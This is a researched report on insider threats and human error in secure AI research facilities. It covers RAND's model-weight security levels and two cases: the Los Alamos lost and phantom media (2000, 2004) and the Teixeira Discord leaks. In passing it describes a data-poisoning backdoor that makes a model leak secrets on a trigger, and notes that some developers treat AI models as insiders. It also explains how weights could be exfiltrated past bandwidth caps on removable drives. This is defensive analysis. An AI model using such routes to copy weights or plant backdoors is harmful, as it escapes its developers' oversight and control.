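# Insider access and human error as failure points in secure AI research facilities

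## What a secure AI facility protects, and who can get at it

A secure AI research facility is a place where a company or a government builds, tests or runs advanced AI models and tries to keep outsiders away from them. It may be an office floor, a data centre or a room inside a weapons laboratory. Guards, locks, encryption and background checks protect it, and each of these defences has to let some people through so they can work. Most of those people mean no harm, but they can still undo much of this expensive security by leaving equipment on a desk, opening a folder to a whole department when four people need it, or starting a long computing job on a Friday evening and going home.

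### What there is to steal or spoil

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, treats them as the main target because they contain the result of the developer's spending on computing power, data and years of research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are old, and *No one is safe* (2026), a ProtoThema news report, puts the investment behind today's strongest models in the billions. A thief avoids that spending but still needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost under half a cent per thousand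 tokens (about 750 words).

Nobody can recall a copied set of weights. The developer still has the original, so nothing is visibly missing, and the copy runs on the thief's own machines with no connection to the developer. A company can close accounts and block dangerous requests only on its own servers, and the safeguards it places around the public version are not copied with the weights. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

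The only natural defence of a leading model's weights is their size. They take up terabytes, so copying them is slow if the outgoing connection is narrow. Two terabytes take about 44 hours to copy over a line capped at 100 megabits per second, but less than half an hour over a 10-gigabit line. A cap on outgoing traffic can therefore give a facility much more time to catch a theft, provided somebody is watching.

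Algorithmic insights lack the bulk of model weights. They are the ideas, code and know-how needed to build a model, and they sit in documents, conversations and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the theft of each. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a single model that becomes outdated. A stolen training method can't be run like a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to having nearly three times the hardware.

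Insights are also much harder to protect. Participants in the study's workshop thought that even the core idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

Training data is less worth stealing, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. The bigger worry is that someone will alter it. In the security sense, a model has integrity if it is the model its developers meant to build, and a person who can change the training data or training code can compromise that integrity without taking anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attack in which someone poisons the data so that the finished model reveals secrets when given a trigger.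 RAND's weights study leaves integrity outside its scope, but the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public plan from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists sabotage and manipulation alongside theft. A cap on outgoing traffic doesn't help against sabotage, because sabotage, unlike theft, doesn't require anything to leave the building.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone, including a contractor, with authorised access to a facility, system or secret. The insider threat is the danger that an insider does harm through that access, on purpose or by mistake.

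Malicious insiders steal or sabotage deliberately. Some act from a grievance or for money. Others act under pressure, or took the job in order to steal. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", which means getting one's own person hired. Malicious insiders have far less money and skill than a criminal gang, but they already have access to the facility.

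Careless insiders are hard to screen for because they have no motive. They misconfigure a server, lose a laptop or talk too freely. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human sources as their top concern. Much of that concern was about employees who let information slip in casual conversation or conference talks, which technical controls alone do little to prevent.

Another kind of insider is the person whose account or badge someone else uses. This person may have done nothing worse than reuse a password, but the door reader and the file server treat the intruder as the employee. The same experts judged that even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed passwords and keys. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them.

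An access log often can't tell these people apart. It records a valid account opening a file that the account has permission to open, and whether that was espionage, a mistake or an impostor is something a human being has to find out afterwards. (Some developers now count AI models among their insiders as well.)

### Clearance, need-to-know, closed rooms and pairs

Governments have worked on this problem for much longer than AI companies have, and four of their ideas recur throughout the subject.

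A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain grade. The American grades are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the most closely held intelligence is divided into compartments that require separate approval. Investigators look at debts, foreign contacts and criminal records, among other things, to predict a person's loyalty and judgement. This is a reasonable way to look for future spies, but it is poor at identifying people who will forget to lock a safe.

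The need-to-know rule lets people see only what their task requires, whatever their clearance, which limits the damage any one person can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take as their central principle a broader form of this rule, compartmentalisation, which divides information so that few people hold a complete insight. Researchers tend to dislike this, since good ideas often come from someone else's project. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over access to weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's partial solution is software that lets researchers use the weights but not easily copy them.

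A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room or building constructed to US government rules for handling the most closely held intelligence. The rules cover walls, doors, locks, alarms and protection against eavesdropping, and staff normally leave their phones outside. Computers inside either connect to classified networks or have no network connection. A protected system with no network connection to the outside has an air gap. These measures work well against eavesdropping by outsiders but do much less to stop a cleared employee from carrying out a document in a pocket.

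Two-person integrity requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with the protected material. The American military applies a version of this rule to nuclear weapons. Under it, a thief has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and someone else is there to see an honest mistake. The software counterpart, dual authorisation, blocks a sensitive action until two authorised people approve it. Anthropic uses a form of this for access to its weights, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Dual authorisation may provide less supervision than a second person in the room, who can keep watching, because the second approver may click and go back to other work.

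### RAND's five security levels

Whether a facility is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND's study of model-weight security therefore sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time and money, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by what it would take to stop each class. The levels draw on interviews with more than 30 experts.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
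|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber units in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
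| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND says systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop the attacker each level is meant for, but at SL5 a developer could only "plausibly" claim to. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, which are best read as informed estimates. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no defence would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

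Insiders first appear on the scale at SL3, so a developer at SL2 has, by definition, no tested defence against its own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at SL2. It groups a disgruntled researcher with a gang of ten hackers at SL3, though they have little in common, because robust defence against either costs about the same. The measures only partly overlap, and a developer needs both sets to qualify. A company that falls just short of SL3 might be weak against gangs, weak against insiders, or slightly weak against both, and the grade alone doesn't show which. The scale also doesn't deal neatly with a foreign state that bribes an employee, because the attacker then has both an SL5 budget and an insider's access.

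When RAND (2024) announced the study on 30 May 2024, it listed urgent measures that included giving fewer people access to model weights and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. None of the measures was widely used, but RAND thought companies could put them all in place within a year. More detailed guidance has followed. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for the top security level.

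### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* and ProtoThema both relayed the story, but neither names the assessors or gives a grade for any other company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

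This roughly matches an earlier estimate. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also from 2026, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3 and credits Anthropic with a few SL4 measures. For example, Anthropic lets only approved programs run on protected machines. It also limits outgoing traffic, but through network settings rather than the hardware limits that SL4 calls for.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises the company's risk report, which describes protections against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that can combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic therefore does not claim to be able to stop a skilled employee who sets out to take the model weights, and it says that no other leading developer can stop such insiders or states either.

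OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. Anthropic aims to broadly harden its internal systems by 1 July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years, but by 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

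### Classified AI programmes in 2026

"Classified AI programme" covers two activities. In the first, government staff use AI models on classified networks and at weapons laboratories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Once a model's weights are on a government network, the government's employees and contractors become insiders too. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out plans for SL5 data centres for this kind of use, whose internal links include devices that pass data in one direction only.

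The second activity is classified testing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order creates no licensing requirement. The government's access comes with protections against insider risk, which matter because the company depends during that period on the discipline of people it did not hire. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider which of their own staff will need clearances.

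Governments seldom disclose breaches inside programmes like these, since the details would usually be secret. The closest public evidence comes from classified government sites and AI companies. The government sites have clearances, closed rooms and strict rules, but their known breaches did not involve AI material. AI companies have model weights and insights and work at the industry's pace, but mostly without government vetting or SCIFs. A weapons laboratory that runs a leading model shares features with both, so cases from either setting apply to it only partly.

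Such different cases can be compared by asking who could reach the asset, who would have noticed the loss and whether they were on duty, and how long the loss and its discovery took. Everyone with a working badge or password could reach the asset, including people whose jobs never required it. Terabytes of weights might take a weekend to copy, while an employee can reveal a training trick in one sentence over a drink, and the company may never find out.

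## Missing drives at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, 2000 and 2004

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy. The University of California ran it under contract in the early 2000s. The laboratory had vaults, guards, cleared staff and so many security rules that outside reviewers found them confusing, but it still repeatedly lost track of classified storage media between 2000 and 2004. In 2000 two hard drives disappeared from a vault and were later found behind a photocopier. In 2004 staff could not find two disks, the director stopped work across the laboratory, and investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed.

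### Two hard drives behind a photocopier

The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), whose scientists fly out at short notice to find and disable nuclear devices. Team members used the drives in laptops in the field, so each was portable, about the size of a deck of cards. The drives held diagrams and other details of American, French, Russian and Chinese weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. Between missions, the laboratory kept them in a vault in X Division, which designs weapons.

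On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached the site, two team members went to the vault to rescue the equipment and found the drives gone. The rules gave staff eight hours to tell senior managers, but the laboratory's director did not hear until 1 June, according to Baker and Hamilton's *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000). The energy secretary had commissioned that review from the two former members of Congress. On 16 June searchers found both drives behind the photocopier, outside the vault but inside X Division's secure area. Investigators had already searched that spot, according to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000).

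Twenty-six people could enter the vault unescorted and take the drives at any time without leaving a written record. That figure comes from the House Committee on Commerce's *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), the transcript of a hearing that July. About half of the 26, including the vault's custodian, were not on the NEST team and had no need-to-know. Another programme shared the vault, which probably explains why some of them had access. The laboratory had not changed the combination since 1996, although the list of authorised people had changed, so some people no longer on the list could perhaps still open the door.

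Other counts differ slightly. Route Fifty's *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000) gives 28 people with unescorted access and 57 with escorted access, while the Wisconsin Project's *The Real Nuclear Gap* gives 86 in all. Investigators had about 85 people to question and no list of who had been in the vault.

The drives had no sign-out sheet, but GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, told the July hearing that the department had never required one, even for Top Secret documents. The drives were classified Secret, and until 1992 every Secret document needed a unique number, an inventory check every three years, a receipt when it changed hands within a site, and its originator's permission before anyone copied it. The department dropped these requirements that year, partly to match the rest of the government and partly because computers, copiers and fax machines had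 changed how people handled documents.

Witnesses and members of Congress disagreed about whether the old rules would have helped. Tom Bliley, who chaired the full committee, thought they would not have prevented the loss or made the investigation much easier, because paperwork seldom catches people who mean to avoid it. Bruce Tarter, director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, wanted full accountability restored and blamed its removal for looser handling of secrets in general. Bliley's argument holds for thieves, but a colleague who borrowed the drives for legitimate work would probably have signed for them, and the two people at the vault on 7 May would then have known whom to call.

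### Why nobody reported the loss for three weeks

Some employees told Baker and Hamilton that there had been no delay, because the drives did not count as missing until 30 May, when staff established that they had not gone to another laboratory for an exercise. Security officials confirmed the loss the next day, and the director heard the day after that. Laboratory managers rejected the employees' argument, and they were right under the rules, which required anyone who knew of a possible loss to report it immediately. But the employees' account does show how the missing record lengthened the delay. The drives were meant to travel, and because nobody had written down where they were, staff spent more than three weeks ruling out an innocent explanation.

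Fear may also have lengthened the delay in reporting. The department had a "zero tolerance" policy on security violations, and one employee told the reviewers that an earlier campaign to report more violations had ended with officials targeting the people who reported them. Baker and Hamilton recommended scrapping the policy. They did not interview anyone suspected of involvement, so they could not say whether fear had kept these people quiet.

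It was also unclear who was responsible for security. Laboratory managers thought the department essentially was, while some department officials thought the laboratory was. The laboratory's security staff believed that NEST was exempt from their normal oversight. The University of California was responsible under its contract, but a former chair of its advisory committee on the laboratories said he had not known this.

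### What investigators could not prove

Nobody established when the drives left the vault. The last full inventory of NEST equipment was in January. The FBI suspected that the drives had been missing since 28 March, but the Los Angeles Times reported that an inventory had found them in place on 7 April. If the FBI was right, the April inventory recorded two missing drives as present. Baker and Hamilton estimated that the drives had been missing for between six weeks and five months.

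Nor could they say whether the drives had lain behind the photocopier all along or whether someone had put them back. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told senators in June that there was no evidence of espionage, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). Representative Bart Stupak said at the July hearing that the FBI and the department put the loss down to sloppy handling and a possibly criminal attempt to cover it up. Nearly 60 FBI agents had gone to the laboratory when the drives turned up, and officials planned lie-detector tests for everyone with access to the vault. By January 2002 prosecutors had charged nobody, according to a newspaper report that the watchdog group POGO quotes in *Missing Computer Data at Los Alamos?*

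Finding the drives did not show that their contents were safe, because somebody could have copied them during those weeks without leaving a trace, as Representative Ed Bryant pointed out in a statement for the July hearing. While the drives were still missing, a senior official had told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that the government had no choice "but to assume the worst", and it had little more evidence after it got them back.

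### Two disks that never existed

After the loss, Los Alamos planned to put barcodes on its classified media so that staff could count them. Stupak complained at the July hearing that, unlike his local public library's system, the new one would not show who had an item. By 2004 the laboratory was using barcodes to help account for its "classified removable electronic media" (disks, CDs and removable hard drives). At the peak it had more than 80,000 such items, and over 4,500 employees had direct access to them every day.

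Ten disks were unaccounted for in a December 2003 inventory, and another went missing in May 2004, according to the Sun Journal. Officials believed staff had destroyed the disks in both cases without recording it.

Pete Nanos, the laboratory's director, explained the next failure to Congress in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2005). It went as follows:

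1. A custodian of classified material issued barcode labels for disks that a team expected to make, and entered the numbers in the accountability database straight away. The laboratory did not authorise this practice.
2. The team never made two of the disks. The employee who had received the labels did not realise that each one now counted as a classified item, and staff destroyed the unused labels without telling the custodian. The two entries stayed in the database.
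3. The annual inventory in April 2004 should have exposed the mistake, because anyone who looked for the disks would have failed to find them. The inventory was not done properly, and two employees falsified the sheet to show that the disks were there. Their managers did not check it.
4. On 7 July staff looked for the disks and could not find them. They now had a database that listed two classified disks and a signed sheet from April that appeared to confirm them.

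Nanos testified that he had no way of knowing at first that the disks were imaginary. He also said that the laboratory might have solved the mystery quickly without the false sheet, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. News reports that the disks had never existed were circulating by mid-August, as Physics Today's *Los Alamos halts work in wake of apparent security breach* (2004) noted, but neither the laboratory nor the FBI would confirm them. The Energy Department stated its conclusion in a memo dated 21 January 2005, quoted in Mason's *'Missing' top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed*. Nanos claimed only "high confidence" that the disks had never existed, but separate investigations by the department and the FBI reached the same conclusion.

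He fired three employees and suspended four others without pay. Such errors had been more likely because, for many custodians, the job was a part-time duty with low status, little authority and no specific training.

### The shutdown and its disputed cost

Nanos halted all work with classified media on 15 July 2004 and most other work at the laboratory the next day. His reasons included the disks, a laser accident on 14 July that partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection, and managers' concern about a rise in safety and security incidents since 2002.

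GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes the restart. During the shutdown, employees still came to work, and activities that the laboratory considered critical continued. Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and grouped them by risk. All 341 low-risk activities, mostly office and unclassified computer work, were allowed to resume by 18 August. Almost all of the 18 most hazardous activities, which included work with classified media, restarted between October and February. The shutdown officially ended on 27 May 2005, after a little over ten months.

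The laboratory put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO explains the gap with an imaginary unit that spends $10,000 a day on labour, 40 per cent of it on low-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, the laboratory counted only the remaining $6,000 a day, while the NNSA kept counting the full $10,000 until every activity had restarted. The NNSA also included far more of the laboratory's support costs, such as management. GAO accepted neither total, because for most of the shutdown nobody had recorded how employees spent their time.

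Even a correct total would include more than the cost of the barcode error, because reviewers also used the shutdown to look for other problems. They found more than 3,400, of which 430 needed fixing before work could restart. Spending at the department's other sites may be a better guide to the cost of the missing disks alone. Those sites had to stop using classified media from 23 July until they had counted it. They reported spending $13.2 million, and almost all were working again within six weeks.

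### How theft, loss and a clerical error came to look alike

Looking in a vault can't show whether a missing drive or disk was stolen, left behind a photocopier or never made. To find out, an investigator needs to know who last had it. Los Alamos kept no such record in 2000, and its record in 2004 was false. Everyone with access had permission to be in the vault, so their presence there was no clue either.

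Officials then have to treat the loss as a theft until they can show otherwise, which brings in the FBI and stops the work. Because staff can foresee this, an employee who finds an item missing has a strong incentive to spend another week looking for it, or to sign the sheet and hope it turns up.

By contrast, staff at Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, promptly reported a small loss in 2004. They could not find a classified floppy disk during a June inventory and reported it on 30 June, as soon as the inventory was complete, according to Sandia's *Sandia Labs searches for missing floppy disk* (2004). The disk was still missing when Sandia announced the loss, but prompt reporting allowed the search to start while people's memories were fresh.

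### Libraries, custodians and diskless computers

Richardson responded to the 2000 loss by ordering entry and exit logs for vaults and encryption for certain classified media. Encryption would have made a stolen drive much less useful. Baker and Hamilton also suggested two-person rules and an end to shared vaults. They wanted the department to consider sending information to NEST teams over secure links so that nobody had to carry drives.

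The changes after 2004 went further. The laboratory moved its classified media into 20 central libraries, with 14 smaller ones near the places where people worked. Full-time custodians who reported to the security division, and not to the scientists they served, checked items out and back in. They counted everything daily at first, though from February 2005 the NNSA allowed weekly counts. Inspectors also arrived without notice. Nanos gave the House Committee on Energy and Commerce these figures:

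| | Before | March 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms storing the media | 733 | 37 |
| People in direct control of the media | More than 4,500 | About 40 |
| Items | More than 80,000 at the peak | 20,074 |

Most of the fall in the number of items came before the shutdown, when staff moved files onto secure networks and destroyed the disks. Nanos wanted fewer than 2,000 items by the end of September 2006, so he was buying diskless workstations, which keep classified files on a central network and do not need removable drives. This is the most thorough of the remedies because it leaves no drives to lose. It also addresses a weakness of disk libraries, where a librarian can account for every existing disk while somebody copies a file onto a new one. A POGO report from the autumn of 2001 had warned that a trusted insider could still put weapons data on a tape or disk and walk out.

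Security lapses continued at Los Alamos. A February 2005 audit by the department's inspector general sampled 305 people who had left the laboratory and found that staff had not followed the exit procedures for 40 per cent of them, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The laboratory therefore could not be sure that those people had handed in their badges and classified papers. Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *Congress Investigates LANL Security Breaches* reported that by February 2007 Congress was again investigating breaches there, even though a new contractor, a consortium that included the University of California, had taken over. In June 2008 GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* found that the contractor's yearly evaluations still provided too little reward for long-term security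 improvements. The reforms clearly reduced the number of disks and the number of people with access to them, but it is much less certain that they made the laboratory's secrets safer overall.

### How far the two cases carry over to AI

Officials told Baker and Hamilton that each document on the drives that went missing in 2000 was correctly classified as Secret, but the reviewers thought that gathering so many in one small object had changed the risk. They wanted the department to protect such collections according to the value of the whole. Model weights are an extreme case of such a collection, since no single number in them matters on its own. Even a leading model's terabytes of weights now fit on one or a few pocket-sized drives, and an insider who carries them out by hand avoids any cap on outgoing network traffic.

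For an AI company, the obvious lesson is to stop people attaching drives to machines that can read the weights. RAND recommends software that lets researchers use weights but makes them hard to copy, which does roughly the same job as a diskless workstation. Classified AI programmes have a harder problem, because if a model runs behind an air gap, somebody may have to carry the weights in on a drive. That drive needs a named holder, a locked storage place and an accurate inventory record, as the NEST drives did.

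AI companies start from a better position in other respects. NEST needed its secrets to be portable, but a company can keep its weights on servers that staff reach over a network, and those servers can log each access automatically. As far as the hearings show, no vault at Los Alamos kept such a log in 2000.

But a log of this kind matters more for model weights. Los Alamos knew something was wrong because two drives were missing, whereas even a perfect daily inventory can't reveal that someone has copied a model. An inventory does help with a lost backup drive or a forgotten copy, but a carelessly kept one could cause the same kind of false alarm as in 2004.

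A company would also find it harder to respond as Los Alamos did. The government paid most of the shutdown's cost because the NNSA judged almost all of it allowable under its contract. An AI developer that stopped work for months to look for a missing drive would have to pay for the shutdown itself while its competitors kept working. Its managers would therefore have a strong reason to decide early that the drive was probably lost rather than stolen.

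## A night shift in an Air National Guard intelligence unit, 2022 to 2023

Government computers at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts recorded which files Jack Teixeira opened, whereas officials at Los Alamos could not say who had handled the lab's missing drives in 2000. Teixeira's colleagues also noticed four times that he was taking an interest in intelligence he didn't need for his assigned tasks. He still posted classified material online for more than a year. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, after documents from a closed group on the chat platform Discord had spread to Twitter and other public sites.

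Teixeira was 21 and maintained computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing. He leaked on purpose, so he was a malicious insider, but other people's ordinary lapses gave him broad access, hours alone and several extra months to keep leaking. The main account of those lapses is the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), dated August and released that December. The report describes the leaks as alleged because the criminal case was still open. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts in March 2024, and a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*.

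### How a support technician came to read intelligence

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and received a Top Secret clearance, with access to the most closely held intelligence, in June 2021. His main job was to maintain and repair other people's classified workstations. This required access to JWICS, a Top Secret network on which intelligence agencies share their reports, and that access also let him read the reports. The Inspector General noted that IT specialists need access to such a system to maintain it but don't need to see the intelligence on it. From about February 2022, Teixeira opened hundreds of classified documents unrelated to his work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023).

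Some of his colleagues believed that anyone with the right clearance and a JWICS account could read whatever they found there, which ignores the need-to-know requirement. The official rules were partly to blame. A 1995 executive order leaves it to the person who holds the information to decide whether someone else needs to know it. That works when a colleague has to take a paper file out of a safe, but on a website there may be nobody to ask. Newer rules for this grade of intelligence also forbid people to acquire information their duties don't require, but few of the other security standards had added this restriction.

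The unit also encouraged its technicians' curiosity by inviting them to weekly intelligence briefings, under an effort called "know your why", so that they would understand why the networks mattered. The Inspector General called this improper because the briefings contained more highly classified material than the technicians needed and made it harder to question anyone's interest in the subject. The effort was probably a well-meant attempt to include support staff who felt cut off from the unit's real work.

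The Air Force Inspector General's *Directed Inspection on 102 ISRG, Otis ANGB MA* (2023) describes two more weaknesses that inspectors heard about when they visited in May 2023. No permanent barrier separated the technicians' work area from the analysts' desks. An organisation outside the base issued the digital certificates that opened restricted sites, but it could not check whether a request was appropriate or whether the person had since changed jobs. The inspectors did not say whether Teixeira had benefited from either weakness.

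Teixeira's background check had turned up "some negative information", which the Inspector General did not describe. It may have been his suspension from high school in March 2018, after a classmate heard him talk about guns and Molotov cocktails. The officials who approved his clearance did not pass the information to his unit, which might otherwise have reacted faster to later warning signs. Then-Attorney General Merrick Garland said that Teixeira leaked to impress anonymous friends on the internet, a motive that a check of someone's debts and foreign contacts is unlikely to reveal.

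### Three people in the building at night

Teixeira belonged to a three-person night crew. When no intelligence mission was running, those three were the only people in a facility with "open storage", where staff may leave Top Secret papers out because the locked room serves as the safe. Their main duties were to make sure the heating and air conditioning worked and to answer the phones. Maintenance checks and other tasks sometimes left one of them alone in another part of the facility for hours.

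The unit had no technical controls to monitor print jobs and no rules about printed documents. The Inspector General concluded that anyone on the night shift could open JWICS sites and print large quantities of material without detection. The building operated around the clock, but part-time members told the inspectors it had no full-time security officer overnight. Some full-time staff remembered random searches of bags and pockets, but others could not recall any recent ones.

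Teixeira probably printed his documents alone at night, but this is an inference. The Inspector General's summary shows that the night shift gave him the opportunity, though it does not link any leaked document to a particular shift. It also shows that he did not always feel unobserved. He first posted rewritten paragraphs, then around January 2023 began posting photographs of whole documents. He reportedly said he had started taking papers home because he feared being caught transcribing at work.

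His colleagues' presence therefore seems to have pushed him toward a method that was harder to notice. Copying out a report keeps a person at a desk, in view, for some time, while printing it takes seconds. There was then little to stop him from leaving with the printouts. Prosecutors said he photographed documents in the home he shared with his parents.

### Four warnings that stopped inside the squadron

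The Inspector General reconstructed four occasions when members of the unit noticed what Teixeira was doing. In the table below, the detail about his pocket comes from an Air Force memo quoted in *Air Force Superiors Warned Alleged Pentagon Leaker Multiple Times Before Arrest* (2023).

| Date | What colleagues noticed | What the unit did | What security officials heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was reading intelligence on Top Secret sites | Somebody told his supervisor, but nobody wrote it down | Nothing |
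| 15 September 2022 | He was reading intelligence again, and put a handwritten note in his pocket | Told him to shred the note, without checking that he did; ordered him to stop taking notes and doing research he had no need for; wrote a memo | Nothing |
| 25 October 2022 | At a briefing he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with what seemed to be Top Secret information | Ordered him to "cease and desist" from "deep dives"; wrote a second memo | Nothing |
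| 30 January 2023 | He was reading intelligence again | Wrote a third memo; told senior squadron leaders about three of the four incidents | A heavily toned-down account, without the memos |

At the October briefing, leaders asked Teixeira about the classification of what he was citing. He replied that it was classified but also available from open sources. They doubted this but still handled the matter within the squadron. In a court filing quoted in Axios' *Pentagon leak suspect received multiple warnings over classified docs* (2023), prosecutors said that he continued to leak and boast about it after the September and October warnings.

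Three people in his chain of supervision knew they had to report such incidents to security officials and deliberately did not. The Inspector General found that those who knew more about the incidents had feared security officials might "overreact". Baker and Hamilton had heard a similar fear at Los Alamos, but employees there worried about what would happen to anyone who reported a violation, while those at Otis seem to have worried about what security would do to a colleague.

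Other people in the unit were confused about where to report incidents. Some rules allowed a person to report an incident to a supervisor, but a possible compromise of this grade of intelligence had to go to the proper security official. Some part-time members told the inspectors that their responsibility ended once they had notified a supervisor. Some full-time members said they had been trained not to go directly to security, but the inspectors could not confirm that they had been.

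Teixeira was serving under federal orders, so his local commanders had to coordinate any formal punishment with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. Witnesses said this took extra time, and the Inspector General thought it might lead supervisors to write an informal memo instead. Full-time members widely regarded such memos as a "slap on the wrist". By February 2023 Teixeira had three of them, and none had led to a restriction on his computer access.

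People in the unit also trusted one another, often after years of working together, and some called it their family. They left computers unlocked and asked a neighbour to watch them. The 87 full-time members whom the inspectors interviewed rated the unit's enforcement of security at 8.31 out of 10 on average, but the inspectors found that its protection of classified information did not comply with the rules. For example, the unit kept no list of who knew the combinations to its classified containers, and custodians did not change a combination when somebody no longer needed access, which Los Alamos had also failed to do with its vault. The staff's ratings were a poor guide to how secure the unit was, and so was an outside inspection in October 2021, which raised no concerns about information security.

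The Inspector General judged that if any of the three supervisors had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leaks by several months. Nobody can prove this, but the dates support it, since a full report in September or October 2022 would have reached security before he began posting photographs of whole documents.

It would have come too late for the earliest leaks. The Justice Department dates these from about January 2022 and the FBI from as early as February, about five months before anyone is known to have noticed his reading. Only his computer activity could have exposed him that early. Government records later showed what he had opened, but the published findings give no sign that anyone reviewed them at the time. The Air Force had a central office meant to identify possible insider threats by combining computer monitoring,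 personnel records and reports from colleagues. The Inspector General concluded that early reports, and a way to spot unusual behaviour, would have allowed that office to do its job.

### Punishments and proposed changes

The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeants to colonels, for failing to stop Teixeira, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing. CBS News reported that members of Teixeira's squadron the Air Force had suspended earlier were permanently removed. Teixeira still faced military charges when a federal judge sentenced him, according to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024).

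The Air Force also took the whole intelligence group off its mission and gave the work to other units, which were still doing it in December 2023. By then, the group had lost its work for at least eight months because of one technician's leaks and his supervisors' silence. This loss may lead a commander to report the next suspicious technician sooner, but it could also make a squadron even more nervous about telling security anything.

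Riley had told his staff in June 2023 that corrective actions were under way, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*. The inspectors recommended reviewing what access each person needed and settling which official was responsible for which part of security. Members of the unit had more specific ideas:

- limit which accounts can print, and restrict physical access to the printers
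- have two people track each printed document, and check that staff really shred it
- ban opaque bags from the operations floor
- move the technicians' work area off that floor
- put more leaders and security staff on the evening and night shifts

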